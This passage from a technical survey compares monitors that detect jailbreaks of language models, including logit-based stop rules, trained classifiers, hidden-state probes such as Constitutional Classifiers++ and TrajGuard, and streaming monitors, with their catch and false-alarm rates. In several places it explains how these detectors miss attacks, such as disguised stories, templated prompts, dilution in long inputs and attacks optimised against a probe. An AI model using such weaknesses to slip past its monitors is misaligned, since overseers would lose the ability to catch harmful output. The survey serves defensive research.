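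The rule did much worse on harmless requests in the same wrappers as the attacks, where it stopped 46.0% of the answers. Few ordinary users write prompts with GCG strings, but many write fiction or hold long conversations. To reduce these false alarms, the researchers added a gate based on the margin before the first token:

stop if t_cross > 5 and S₀ < 6.3

Harmful requests tend to start with a lower margin than harmless ones in the same wrapper, so the gate keeps many harmless answers from being flagged. It cut the false alarm rate to 12.6%, but the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 13.1% to 22.5%.

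The gate cut false alarms to zero on Qwen and Gemma and to 6.1% on Llama, but only from 45.6% to 44.4% on Mistral. Differences in the average starting margin may explain this. Harmless requests started at about 12.5 to 12.9 on Qwen, well above the threshold of 6.3, but at 3.1 to 5.3 on Mistral, so almost all harmless requests there fell below it. An operator would have to set the threshold separately for each model.

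### Learning the shape of the scores

A trained detector can learn which patterns in the scores accompany an attack, so it doesn't need a word list. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, noticed that when a model starts its reply to an ordinary question, one or two tokens usually take most of the probability. Under a jailbreak, the probability is spread over more tokens.

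The detector takes the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions of the answer and records the negative logarithm of each probability. A token with a probability of 90% gives a value of 0.11, and one with 1% gives 4.61. Only these 250 numbers, without the tokens themselves, go to a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples. The method is "single-pass" because it queries the protected model only once, whereas some earlier defences generate ten answers to altered versions of the prompt.

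Candogan and colleagues trained the detector separately for each model, using successful attacks and ordinary questions.

| Test set | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG attacks flagged | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| AutoDAN attacks flagged (prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm) | 100% | 95.8% |
| PAIR attacks flagged (prompts rewritten by another model) | not tested | 79.3% |
| PAP attacks flagged (persuasion) | not tested | 84.0% |
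| General instructions flagged by mistake | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| Factual questions flagged by mistake | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The detector took 0.23 seconds per prompt on Llama 2 and 0.36 seconds on Vicuna. It needs few examples on a well-aligned model. With only one example of each attack type, it caught 96.6% of the attacks on Llama 2.

These results can't be compared with those for the margin because the tasks differ. Park and colleagues separated successful attempts from failed ones. Candogan and colleagues used only successful attacks and compared them with ordinary questions, which differ from the attacks in topic, length and style as well as outcome. Their test doesn't show whether the detector would flag an attack the model refuses.

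The detector also depends on being trained on similar attacks. On Vicuna, a version trained only on GCG caught 98.0% of GCG attacks but 5.3% of PAIR attacks and no AutoDAN attacks. A version trained on AutoDAN caught no GCG attacks. Training did carry over between related methods. The version trained on PAIR caught 84.0% of PAP attacks, which also use a language model to write the prompt. Retraining takes a few seconds, so an operator can quickly add a newly discovered attack to the training data.

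Detectors can also flag harmless requests of a kind missing from their training data. The Vicuna detector flagged 67.6% of programming prompts when it was trained without any. Adding 200 programming examples lowered this to 8.6%. The Llama 2 detector flagged 0.2% without any such examples. Vicuna may be harder to protect, or its scores for code may resemble its scores under attack.

The researchers checked whether the detector was just reacting to the opening "Sure, here is", which GCG and AutoDAN are designed to elicit. They told Vicuna to start its answers to harmless questions with those words, and the false-positive rate fell from 11.8% to 0.5%. The detector was therefore responding to something else in the scores.

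They also tried to make a GCG attack evade the detector by keeping the scores close to those for harmless prompts. None of these attacks on Llama 2 succeeded within 500 steps, while ordinary GCG usually needed between 20 and 300. This suggests that evading the detector conflicts with jailbreaking the model, but the trials covered only one attack method and one model, with two random starting points for each request.

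### Estimating how often a prefix turns harmful

The detectors above learn from a single outcome for each attempt, but a model that samples its tokens at random can continue the same prefix in different ways, some harmful and some not. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a detector to predict the share of possible continuations that would be unsafe.

To label a prefix, they have the model continue it 16 times, for up to 512 tokens each, and a judge classifies every result:

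label = (number of unsafe continuations) / 16

Suppose a model has written "Sure, here is an overview of how these devices". In 12 of the 16 continuations it gives building instructions, in three it describes the devices' history, and in one it refuses. The label is 12/16, or 0.75. A conventional data set would label the prefix either safe or unsafe, depending on which continuation the model happened to write.

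The training loss compares the prediction p with the label c:

loss = −[c × ln(p) + (1 − c) × ln(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest when the detector's prediction matches the label, so training pushes the detector toward the right degree of uncertainty. For a label of 0.75, a prediction of 0.75 gives a loss of 0.562, while 0.50 gives 0.693 and an overconfident 0.95 gives 0.787.

Labels based on 16 samples are only estimates. When the researchers compared them with labels based on 128 samples, 3.6% of prefixes crossed the safe–unsafe threshold. With 8 samples, 5.6% did.

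ProbGuard takes the prompt and the 50 most likely tokens at each position as input. It converts the tokens to its own vocabulary, so one detector can work with several models. At each position, it then multiplies each candidate token's vector by that token's probability and adds up the results. If "Sure" had a probability of 60% and "Sorry" 40%, the input would be 0.6 times the vector for "Sure" plus 0.4 times the vector for "Sorry". Unlike the margin, ProbGuard requires a second language model, with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters.

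The researchers measured the accuracy of ProbGuard's predictions with the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and label. After ten tokens from Qwen3 8B, on prompts from a safety data set called PKU, the largest ProbGuard scored 0.0141, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.12. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard scored 0.1151, or a typical error of about 0.34. Some advantage was to be expected, because ProbGuard was trained on labels of exactly this kind, with prompts from the same data sets, while the other guards were trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

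A further experiment suggests that most of this advantage comes from ProbGuard's labels. The researchers trained a version on the same labels but gave it only the tokens the model wrote, without their probabilities.

| Protected model | Brier score, text only | Brier score, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0159 | 0.0141 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0286 | 0.0227 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0055 | 0.0043 |

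The probabilities helped on all three models, but for Qwen3 the text-only version achieved about 98% of the improvement over Qwen3Guard. On a second measure of calibration, which compares average predictions with average labels, the text-only version did better than the version with probabilities on two of the three models.

Waiting for more tokens lowered the largest ProbGuard's Brier score only slightly, from 0.0174 after five tokens to 0.0157 after 20. The prompt and the first few words therefore contained most of the information the detector could use, at least in data sets of requests about harmful topics.

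Huang and colleagues also used the predictions to stop answers after ten tokens. They ran six attack methods on Qwen3 8B with 100 requests each from the AdvBench and HarmBench collections, and GPT-5 judged the results.

| Detector | Average ASR, AdvBench | Average ASR, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
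| ProbGuard 0.6B | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| ProbGuard 8B | 0.8% | 0.7% |

The paper gives no false-positive rate for harmless requests under this stop rule. A detector that stopped every answer would have an ASR of 0%, so the table alone can't show that ProbGuard is the best choice. In ProbGuard's model card, the developers recommend testing it on the kind of traffic it will handle and, where the stakes are high, combining it with a check of the response. They also note that most of the evaluation was in English.

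### Testing whether a disclaimer would fit

Models that have just given harmful instructions sometimes add a warning that the content is illegal. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this tendency to check an answer while the model is still writing it. At randomly chosen points, the method appends "Note that this is" to a hidden copy of the unfinished answer and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical".

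The score is the average negative log probability of the tokens in "illegal and unethical". The system stops the answer if the score falls below 2.0, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability above about 13.5% per token. After a pancake recipe, the phrase would be far less likely and the score much higher.

The method works without training, but a fine-tuned copy of the model does better. The original model writes the answer, and the copy, trained to give the disclaimer a high probability only after harmful text, checks it. With checks at 20% of the tokens, the original Qwen2.5 let through 9.7% of attacks across three types and wrongly refused 23 harmless prompts from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. The fine-tuned copy let through 6.8% and refused 18.

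Zhao and colleagues also compared checks during the answer with a single check at the end. The table gives the average ASR over the same three types of attack, calculated from their defence success rates.

| When the system checks | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.4% | 89.5% |
| Once, after the whole answer | 58.9% | 15.5% |
| At 5% of the tokens | 10.7% | 3.1% |
| At 20% of the tokens | 6.8% | 2.2% |

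On Qwen2.5, the detector did much worse when it checked this signal only after the whole answer was written. The disclaimer was most likely immediately after harmful text and became less likely as the answer continued, so a check at the end can miss harm in the middle.

The comparison favours repeated checks, because each one adds a chance of catching harmful text as well as a chance of a false alarm. The experiment used the same threshold throughout, and the paper doesn't report how many harmless prompts the single check refused. With a threshold that flagged text more readily, the single check might have caught more attacks while raising no more false alarms than the repeated checks.

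### Scores that judge the request

Detectors can also use next-token scores to assess a request before the protected model starts to answer. *SelfGrader* has a model grade the user's prompt and uses that model's scores for number tokens. The grader can be the protected model or a separate one.

SelfGrader's standard scale runs from 0 to 100, but a scale from 0 to 9 is easier to follow. Suppose the model, when asked how malicious a prompt is, gives "7" a probability of 50%, "8" 30% and "5" 20%. The weighted average is 6.9. A second instruction asks how benign the same prompt is, and the weighted average is 2.4. SelfGrader reverses the second grade and averages the two:

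score = ½ × 6.9 + ½ × (9 − 2.4) = 6.75

The weighted average is above the threshold of 4.5, the middle of the scale, so the system would block the prompt. A written grade would have been "7" in this example whether the probability of "7" was 50% or 99%, while the weighted average changes with that probability.

SelfGrader needs both its question about maliciousness and its question about benignness. In tests on Llama 3 8B, it let 2.5% of jailbreak prompts through and blocked 1.9% of harmless ones. It blocked 29.3% of the harmless prompts when the question about benignness was removed, and let 48.5% of the jailbreak prompts through when the question about maliciousness was removed. It also needs the graded examples in its instructions, since 70.3% of the jailbreak prompts got through without them.

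SelfGrader lowered the average attack success rate on Llama 3 from 10.0% to 0.1%. Llama 3 refused most of these attacks without SelfGrader, so many of the prompts that SelfGrader blocked would have failed anyway. Blocking them makes it a good detector of attempts, but its pass rate does not measure how well it predicts whether an attack will succeed. The check took 0.77 seconds and answering took 0.86 seconds, so grading the prompt before answering would nearly double the wait.

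*Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the grading instructions. It compares how likely the model is to open its answer with phrases of agreement and with phrases of refusal. The software calculates these probabilities directly, so the model doesn't have to write any of the phrases. Because of the KV cache, the check takes little longer than producing the first token.

The phrases come from an automatic search on a small set of harmless and harmful prompts, which starts with an empty phrase, extends it token by token and keeps the versions whose average log-probability differs most between the two groups. If "Here is" averaged −0.5 after harmless prompts and −3.0 after harmful ones, the difference of +2.5 would make it a candidate for the agreement set. If "I cannot" averaged −6.0 after harmless prompts and −1.0 after harmful ones, the difference of −5.0 would make it a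 candidate for the refusal set. Yang and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of common guard classifiers, without running a second model.

Prefix Probing and the stop rule from Park and colleagues use similar scores in opposite ways. Prefix Probing marks a request as harmful when the model has a strong tendency to refuse, whereas the stop rule lets the answer continue when the model tends to refuse, because it will probably refuse on its own. Each can be right for its own task, since harmful requests generally make refusal more likely, but the ones that succeed are those the model doesn't refuse.

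This points to a weakness in judging requests by the model's tendency to refuse them. A jailbreak is meant to remove that tendency, and if it does so before the first token, a harmful request may look harmless. This may have happened with DeepInception on Mistral in the data from Park and colleagues, where the average margin before the first token was 3.04 for harmful requests and 3.10 for harmless ones in the same wrapper. DeepInception on Mistral was also the most successful attack in the experiment, with an ASR of 80%.

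### Who has access to the scores

An interface to another firm's model may provide only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, or none, and the detectors differ in how many probabilities they need.

| Method | Scores it needs | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal Logit Observability (Park and colleagues) | Up to about 100 chosen tokens at every position | Whether an attempt is succeeding |
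| Single-pass detection (Candogan and colleagues) | The 50 most likely tokens at five positions | Whether the prompt is an attack |
| ProbGuard (Huang and colleagues) | The 50 most likely tokens at each early position | How often the answer would turn unsafe |
| Disclaimer test (Zhao and colleagues) | The probability of a chosen phrase after part of the answer | Whether the text so far is harmful |
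| *SelfGrader* | 101 number tokens from the grading model | Whether the request is harmful |
| Prefix Probing (Yang and colleagues) | The probability of chosen phrases after the prompt | Whether the request is harmful |

Limited access harms the margin most, because its words are rarely among the most likely tokens. "Sorry" and "Certainly", for example, are both implausible in the middle of a sentence. In a simulation with Llama 3.1, the 20 most likely tokens included only about 2% to 3% of the tokens on each of the two word lists. Margins calculated from those 20 tokens had almost no correlation with the real ones. Even with the 200 most likely tokens, the correlation was only 0.04 for GCG and 0.47 for the multi-turn attack.

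Single-pass detection works better when only the top few scores are available, because it uses whichever tokens are most likely. Candogan and colleagues could obtain only the top five scores at each position from OpenAI's models, so they used 25 positions instead of five. The detector caught 87.2% of attacks on GPT-3.5, 85.0% on GPT-4 and 91.2% on GPT-4o mini, with false-positive rates of 10.0%, 9.5% and 13.3% respectively. The GPT-4 detection rate comes from only 40 attacks. Using the extra positions delays the verdict by 20 tokens, or 0.4 seconds at 50 tokens per second.

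The disclaimer test and Prefix Probing need an interface that accepts a phrase chosen by the operator and returns its probability. A list of likely next tokens is not enough. SelfGrader needs no scores from the protected model if the operator runs a separate open model as the grader. An operator without any scores could still use ProbGuard's type of label to train a detector that reads only the text of the unfinished answer.

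## Probes that read the model's hidden states

A model's hidden states can hold information about the text that has little effect on its next-token scores. A probe checks these states for signs of harm and can score every token of an answer with almost no extra computation. The hard part is combining the probe's scores for thousands of tokens into one decision.

### A linear probe on one token

The simplest probe takes the hidden state h of one token at one layer. It multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function σ then turns this sum, the probe's own logit, into a probability:

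z = w·h + b

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had weights (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5. Then z = 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, and p is 73%. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Training adjusts the weights until harmful examples get high scores and harmless ones get low scores.

Many probes use the last token of the prompt, whose hidden state can reflect everything before it. In *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) trained a small neural network to detect jailbreak attempts from the hidden states of several layers before the model writes its first token. Its ROC-AUC on Llama 3.2 3B was 0.989.

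However, one token can be a poor summary of a disguised request. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested last-token probes trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts. Each harmful test request appeared both plain and inside a jailbreak template. The harmless test requests were the dangerous-sounding questions from XSTest.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
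|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in a template | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| XSTest questions (false alarms) | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed jailbreaks. In all of them, the probe gave a high score to the request's tokens earlier in the prompt, but the score had dropped by the last token.

Taking the probe's highest score anywhere in the prompt caught every jailbreak but also flagged every XSTest question. The probe was trained only on last tokens, so its scores at other positions may not be meaningful. A statistical model of how the hidden states change over the prompt caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged only 6% to 15% of the XSTest questions.

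### Scoring every token of an answer

The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a new verdict at each token. Cunningham and colleagues join the token's hidden states from all layers into one long vector ψ_t and apply a linear probe to it:

z_t = w·ψ_t + b

A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless answer, and in a streaming system one false alarm is enough to stop the answer. During training, the researchers therefore average the logits over a sliding window of M = 16 tokens:

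z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

If one of 16 tokens has a logit of +8 and the others have −3, the average is −2.3, which gives a probability of 9%. Without smoothing, that one token would score 99.97%. Sixteen tokens in a row with a logit of +2 give a probability of 88%, so the probe still responds to sustained evidence.

In use, the software replaces the window with an exponential moving average:

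z̄_t = α × z_t + (1 − α) × z̄_{t−1}

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older tokens lose influence. The software stores only one number per answer, whereas a window would need the last 16 scores.

### Why a shared opening misleads ordinary training

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score unfinished ones. Suppose two exchanges, A and B, have the same prompt and the same harmless first sentences. A then gives instructions for making a poison and is labeled 1, while B gives safety advice and is labeled 0.

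The hidden states for the shared opening are identical, so the probe must give both openings the same probability p. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the opening contributes:

loss = −ln(p) − ln(1 − p)

The first term comes from A and the second from B. The loss is lowest at p = 0.5, where its slope, −1/p + 1/(1 − p), is zero and its value is 1.39. If the probe correctly treats the opening as harmless, giving it 1.8%, the loss rises to 4.04. Ordinary training therefore pushes the probe towards 50% on text that contains nothing harmful.

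A forecast of 50% would be right, since one of the two continuations is harmful. ProbGuard, described in the previous section, is trained to make this kind of forecast. A probe meant to flag harm only once it appears should give a low score here.

Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving each position t its own weight a_t in the loss:

loss = Σ_t a_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

a_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

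BCE is the cross-entropy loss at one position, y is the label of the exchange, and the sum over s covers all scored positions. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The researchers used τ = 1. A very high τ would weight all positions nearly equally, while a τ near zero would put nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring position.

An invented example shows the effect. Answers A and B share an opening that makes up half of the scored positions in each. Both probes in the table give the rest of A a logit of +3 (95%) and the rest of B a logit of −4 (1.8%). They differ only in how they score the opening.

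| Score for the opening | Exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | A (harmful) | 2.03 | 0.05 |
| 1.8% | B (harmless) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1.8% | Total | 2.05 | 0.07 |
| 50% | A (harmful) | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 50% | B (harmless) | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| 50% | Total | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The probe that scores the opening at 50% has the lower loss with equal weights, but with softmax weights the probe that scores it at 1.8% has a loss about ten times lower. In exchange A, the softmax gives the low-scoring opening only 0.09% of the weight, so its mismatch with the label hardly affects the loss. In exchange B, an opening scored at 50% receives 98% of the weight, so the false alarm counts almost fully toward the loss.

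To get a low loss on a harmful exchange, the probe has to give at least part of it a high score. The weights in each exchange add up to one, so if every position in A scored 1.8%, A's loss would be 4.02. The loss does little to reward an early flag, though, because one confidently flagged passage near the end can take nearly all the weight.

### The probe against separate classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data. The researchers compared the probe with two separate exchange classifiers, a small one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one about a third of its size. They set the threshold of each detector so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public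 collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

The probe's attack success rate was about 1.4%, lower than the extra-small classifier's and almost as low as the small one's. Probes that used fewer layers did worse, as did probes trained without smoothing or without the softmax weights. Removing both smoothing and the softmax weights gave the worst result. Windows shorter or longer than about 16 tokens let more attacks through.

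The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. All three detectors had the same refusal rate on WildChat, so the extra false alarms would mainly affect users whose work resembles the forbidden topics.

The experiment counted an attack as blocked if the detector raised a flag at any point in the answer, even on the last sentence, when a user might already have read the harmful part. The researchers note that this may underestimate the attack success rate. The set of attacks was also fixed, so the people who wrote them could not adapt to the probe. Anthropic later put a probe of this kind in front of a slower classifier and had people attack the combined system.

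The strongest argument for the probe is its cost. For a model with L layers and d numbers in each hidden state, an all-layer probe needs one multiplication and one addition per number:

2 × L × d = 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with N parameters needs roughly 2N operations per token, or 8 billion for a model with 4 billion parameters. Over a 600-token answer, that adds up to about 4.8 trillion operations. The probe in this example would need about 226 million, which is about 21,000 times fewer.

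This arithmetic leaves out the work of getting the hidden states to the probe while the model serves many users at once. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library for this. An operator can make the model wait for the probe, which can then stop the request before the next token. The probe can also run alongside the model without slowing it, but the model may then write more text before the probe's result arrives.

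### Reusing more of the protected model

In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues explored how much of the protected model's computation a classifier could reuse. They trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The classifiers judged only prompts, so the results concern attempts to get harmful information, not whether those attempts succeeded.

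The study compared three linear probes. A mean probe averages the hidden states of all tokens and scores the result. A running-average probe scores each token, smooths the scores with α = 0.5 and takes the highest smoothed value. A suffix probe appends a question about whether the text is harmful and scores the hidden state at the end of that question, which works much like the gist token in *Test-Time Immunization*.

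The researchers also copied the model's last layer and retrained the copy as a classifier. The copy takes its input from the layers below, which the model has already run, so the only extra computation is running the copy and processing the short question at the end.

| Classifier | Illustrative cost, as a share of the protected model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than a separate model costing 0.6% |
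| Running-average probe | 0.1% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | About the same as the running-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as a separate model costing 25% |

Anthropic keeps the size of its models secret, so the compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative rather than measured. The performance measure averages recall over false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range that matters most to an operator. Retraining up to 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one.

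The mean probe did badly because averaging dilutes a short harmful passage. Suppose a 10,000-token prompt contains a harmful passage of 20 tokens that each score 95%, while the rest score 2%. The average score is 2.2%, hardly different from that of a harmless prompt. A running average with α = 0.5 reaches almost 95% by the end of the harmful passage. But two harmless tokens in a row that happen to score 95% are enough to lift it from 2% to 72%, and this is more likely to happen in a longer text.

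The attacks in the test came partly from people trying to get past other classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues warned in the 2025 study that probes might be weaker under direct attack, in part because they depend on the same model the attacker is manipulating.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Google DeepMind encountered the weaknesses of both averages when it built probes for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using hidden states from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly all of the 3,175 training examples were short prompts, and only 41 were conversations with several turns. The researchers then tested the probes on other kinds of input, including prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, with a short request before, after or between large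 amounts of code.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
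| Attention probe with a moving window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The mean probe missed almost every long attack. The running-average probe caught nearly all of them, but it also flagged about one in seven harmless long prompts and three-quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations. Those conversations were all about cybersecurity and were designed to resemble attacks, so the rate would be lower in ordinary traffic. The percentages in that column are also consistent with a test set of only 61 conversations, which would make small differences between the probes unreliable.

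An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token and takes a weighted average. This works well in short prompts, but in long ones the harmful tokens' share of the total weight can become very small. If each of 20 harmful tokens had 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they would hold only about 2% of the total in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. Training on long prompts fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much.

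Kramár and colleagues found a less demanding remedy, which is to change how the probe combines the token scores. Their preferred design computes a weighted average of the scores within a moving window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as the probe's score. The rest of the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage, and a single odd token has less influence than it would if the probe used the highest token score. This probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks, even though its training data contained no long prompts.

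Disguised requests remained hard to detect. The preferred probe missed 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, while the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. Their error rates across all the tests, weighted heavily towards avoiding false alarms on ordinary traffic, were 2.6% and 2.0%, with wide margins of error. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google has since deployed probes against misuse in Gemini, but the study covered only prompts and didn't test whether a probe could flag an answer partway through.

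Harmless text can also differ from the data used to set a threshold. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set the threshold of a linear probe on Vicuna 7B to flag about 1% of a collection of general instructions. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in a jailbreak benchmark, which cover topics close to those of the harmful prompts. A refusal rate measured on general conversation, such as the 0.1% on WildChat, therefore poorly predicts how often a probe would interrupt a chemist or a security engineer.

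The layer a probe reads affects what it learns. Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with a ROC-AUC of 0.933. An early-layer probe scored only 0.643 on that task but 0.866 at telling two sets of harmless prompts apart, which suggests that it mostly detected topic or style. Even the middle-layer probe blocked none of the attacks that Alotaibi and Ahmed optimised to evade it.

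### Labels for parts of a conversation

The softmax-weighted loss makes up for labels that don't specify where the harm begins. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) added that information to the labels in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their Iris Cyber Probe protects Beam, a Reflection AI model that can carry out long tasks as an agent using software tools.

A language model divides each training conversation into chunks, such as a request, an action or an explanation, and labels each chunk as harmful or safe. If the labels conflict or remain uncertain, the chunk has no effect of its own on the loss. In the earlier example, the shared opening of exchanges A and B could be a separate chunk labeled safe in both. A version of the softmax-weighted loss then gives the most weight to the most suspicious tokens within each chunk.

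The probe is also more complex than a linear one. It compresses the hidden states from several layers and feeds them into a small recurrent network, which updates a running memory of the conversation at every token. The probe has about 350,000 parameters. Unlike a fixed average, the network can learn which information to keep, so an earlier request can affect how it scores a later command.

Alfano and colleagues set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless conversations. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in new conversations, while Kimi K3, a language model reading the text, caught 72.7% at the same limit. The training and test labels came from the same labelling procedure, which may have favoured the probe. The 5% limit is far looser than the 0.1% Anthropic used on WildChat, although these harmless conversations were harder than WildChat's.

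The researchers also replayed attacks that people had developed against Beam. The probe reduced the estimated attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, with a flag at any point before the end of the response again counted as a block. Running the probe on an extra processor slowed text generation by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

### Following an answer as it drifts

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden states without training a probe. It is based on the idea that a jailbreak can make a prompt look harmless, but the hidden states will move towards those of harmful text as the model writes its answer.

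The method first needs a map of harmless and harmful hidden states, which the researchers built from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. For each of eight layers, the software reduces the hidden states to 64 numbers and calculates the centre and spread of each group. When the model writes a new token, the software measures the distance from its hidden state to both centres:

r = (distance to the harmless centre) − (distance to the harmful centre)

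The distances account for how widely each group spreads in each direction. If a hidden state is 9 units from the harmless centre and 6 from the harmful one, r is +3, so the token is closer to the harmful group.

The software smooths these values over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and averages them across the eight layers. The result r̄ then enters a running score:

score_t = 0.2 × r̄_t + 0.8 × score_{t−1}

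An alarm requires three scores in a row at or above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 99.5% of scores on harmless text fell below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and r̄ jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. Over the first six tokens after the jump, the score would rise to 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59, 0.67 and 0.74. The smoothing and the three-score rule would therefore delay the alarm until the sixth token, even though the signal is clear from the first.

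When the alarm goes off, the system pauses the answer. A language model then reads the prompt and the partial answer and classifies the text as safe or unsafe. In the main experiments, the model doing this check was the protected model with a special instruction. If the text is classified as unsafe, the system stops the answer. Otherwise, it resets the score to zero and the protected model continues.

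Liu and colleagues tested 12 types of jailbreak on four models, with answers of up to about 128 tokens. The method reduced the average attack success rate from 52% to 2% on Llama 2 and from 57% to 4% on Llama 3.1. On Mistral and Vicuna, the rate fell from 75% to 10% and 5%, respectively. For seven of the 12 attacks, the method detected the jailbreak after an average of 18 to 33 tokens. DeepInception, which uses nested stories, took 86 tokens to detect, or 1.7 seconds at 50 tokens per second.

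The number of consecutive high scores needed for an alarm shows what the method gains by waiting. These are the results on Vicuna:

| High scores needed in a row | Average attack success rate | Additional false positives on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8.9 percentage points |
| 3 | 5% | 1.5 percentage points |
| 5 | 10% | 0.8 percentage points |

The summary of *TrajGuard* gives a false-positive rate below 1.5%, but this figure counts only the refusals the method added to those Vicuna already made. The harmless test set had 250 XSTest questions and 200 general instructions from the Alpaca collection. Without any defence, Vicuna refused 37% of the XSTest questions. *TrajGuard* raised this to 38.5%, an increase of about four questions, and added no refusals on Alpaca. With only 450 harmless prompts, the test also can't establish whether the method could meet a false-positive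 limit such as 0.1%.

Much of the precision comes from the judge. On XSTest, the hidden-state score triggered the judge about once for every two questions. Removing the judge and stopping every answer that raised an alarm increased false positives on the harmless prompts by 18.4 percentage points. Using the hidden states to decide when to call the judge reduced delay. The full method added 190 milliseconds per answer, while calling the judge every 40 tokens added 750 milliseconds with the same false-positive rate.

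The average delay was 5.2 milliseconds per token. For a model that writes 50 tokens per second, this would increase the time for a 600-token answer from 12 seconds to about 15. Nearly all the delay came from the judge, since the hidden-state calculations added only 0.8 milliseconds per answer.

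## Detectors trained to judge an unfinished answer

A detector that runs during generation has to score unfinished answers, or prefixes, but most training data have one label per whole answer. As the previous section showed, applying that label to every prefix gives the detector wrong training labels when a harmful answer opens harmlessly. One shortcut is to train a classifier on whole answers and run it on prefixes.

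Li, Sheng and colleagues measured how much that shortcut reduces performance. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on whole answers, then tested them both on whole answers and on each answer as it grew. The table also includes their Streaming Content Monitor, which they trained to judge unfinished answers.

| Model | Size | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on whole answers | 1.5 billion | 98.3% | 1.9% |
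| Trained on whole answers, run on prefixes | 1.5 billion | 98.7% | 20.8% |
| Streaming Content Monitor | 1.5 billion | 98.0% | 2.1% |
| Trained and tested on whole answers | 7 billion | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Trained on whole answers, run on prefixes | 7 billion | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| Streaming Content Monitor | 7 billion | 97.2% | 2.3% |

The classifiers trained on whole answers still caught nearly all the harmful answers when given only prefixes, but the larger one flagged more than a third of the harmless ones. These classifiers had not been trained on unfinished text, and each new prefix was another chance to make a mistake. Researchers have tried several ways to fix this, which differ mainly in how much labelling they need.

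### A label for every token

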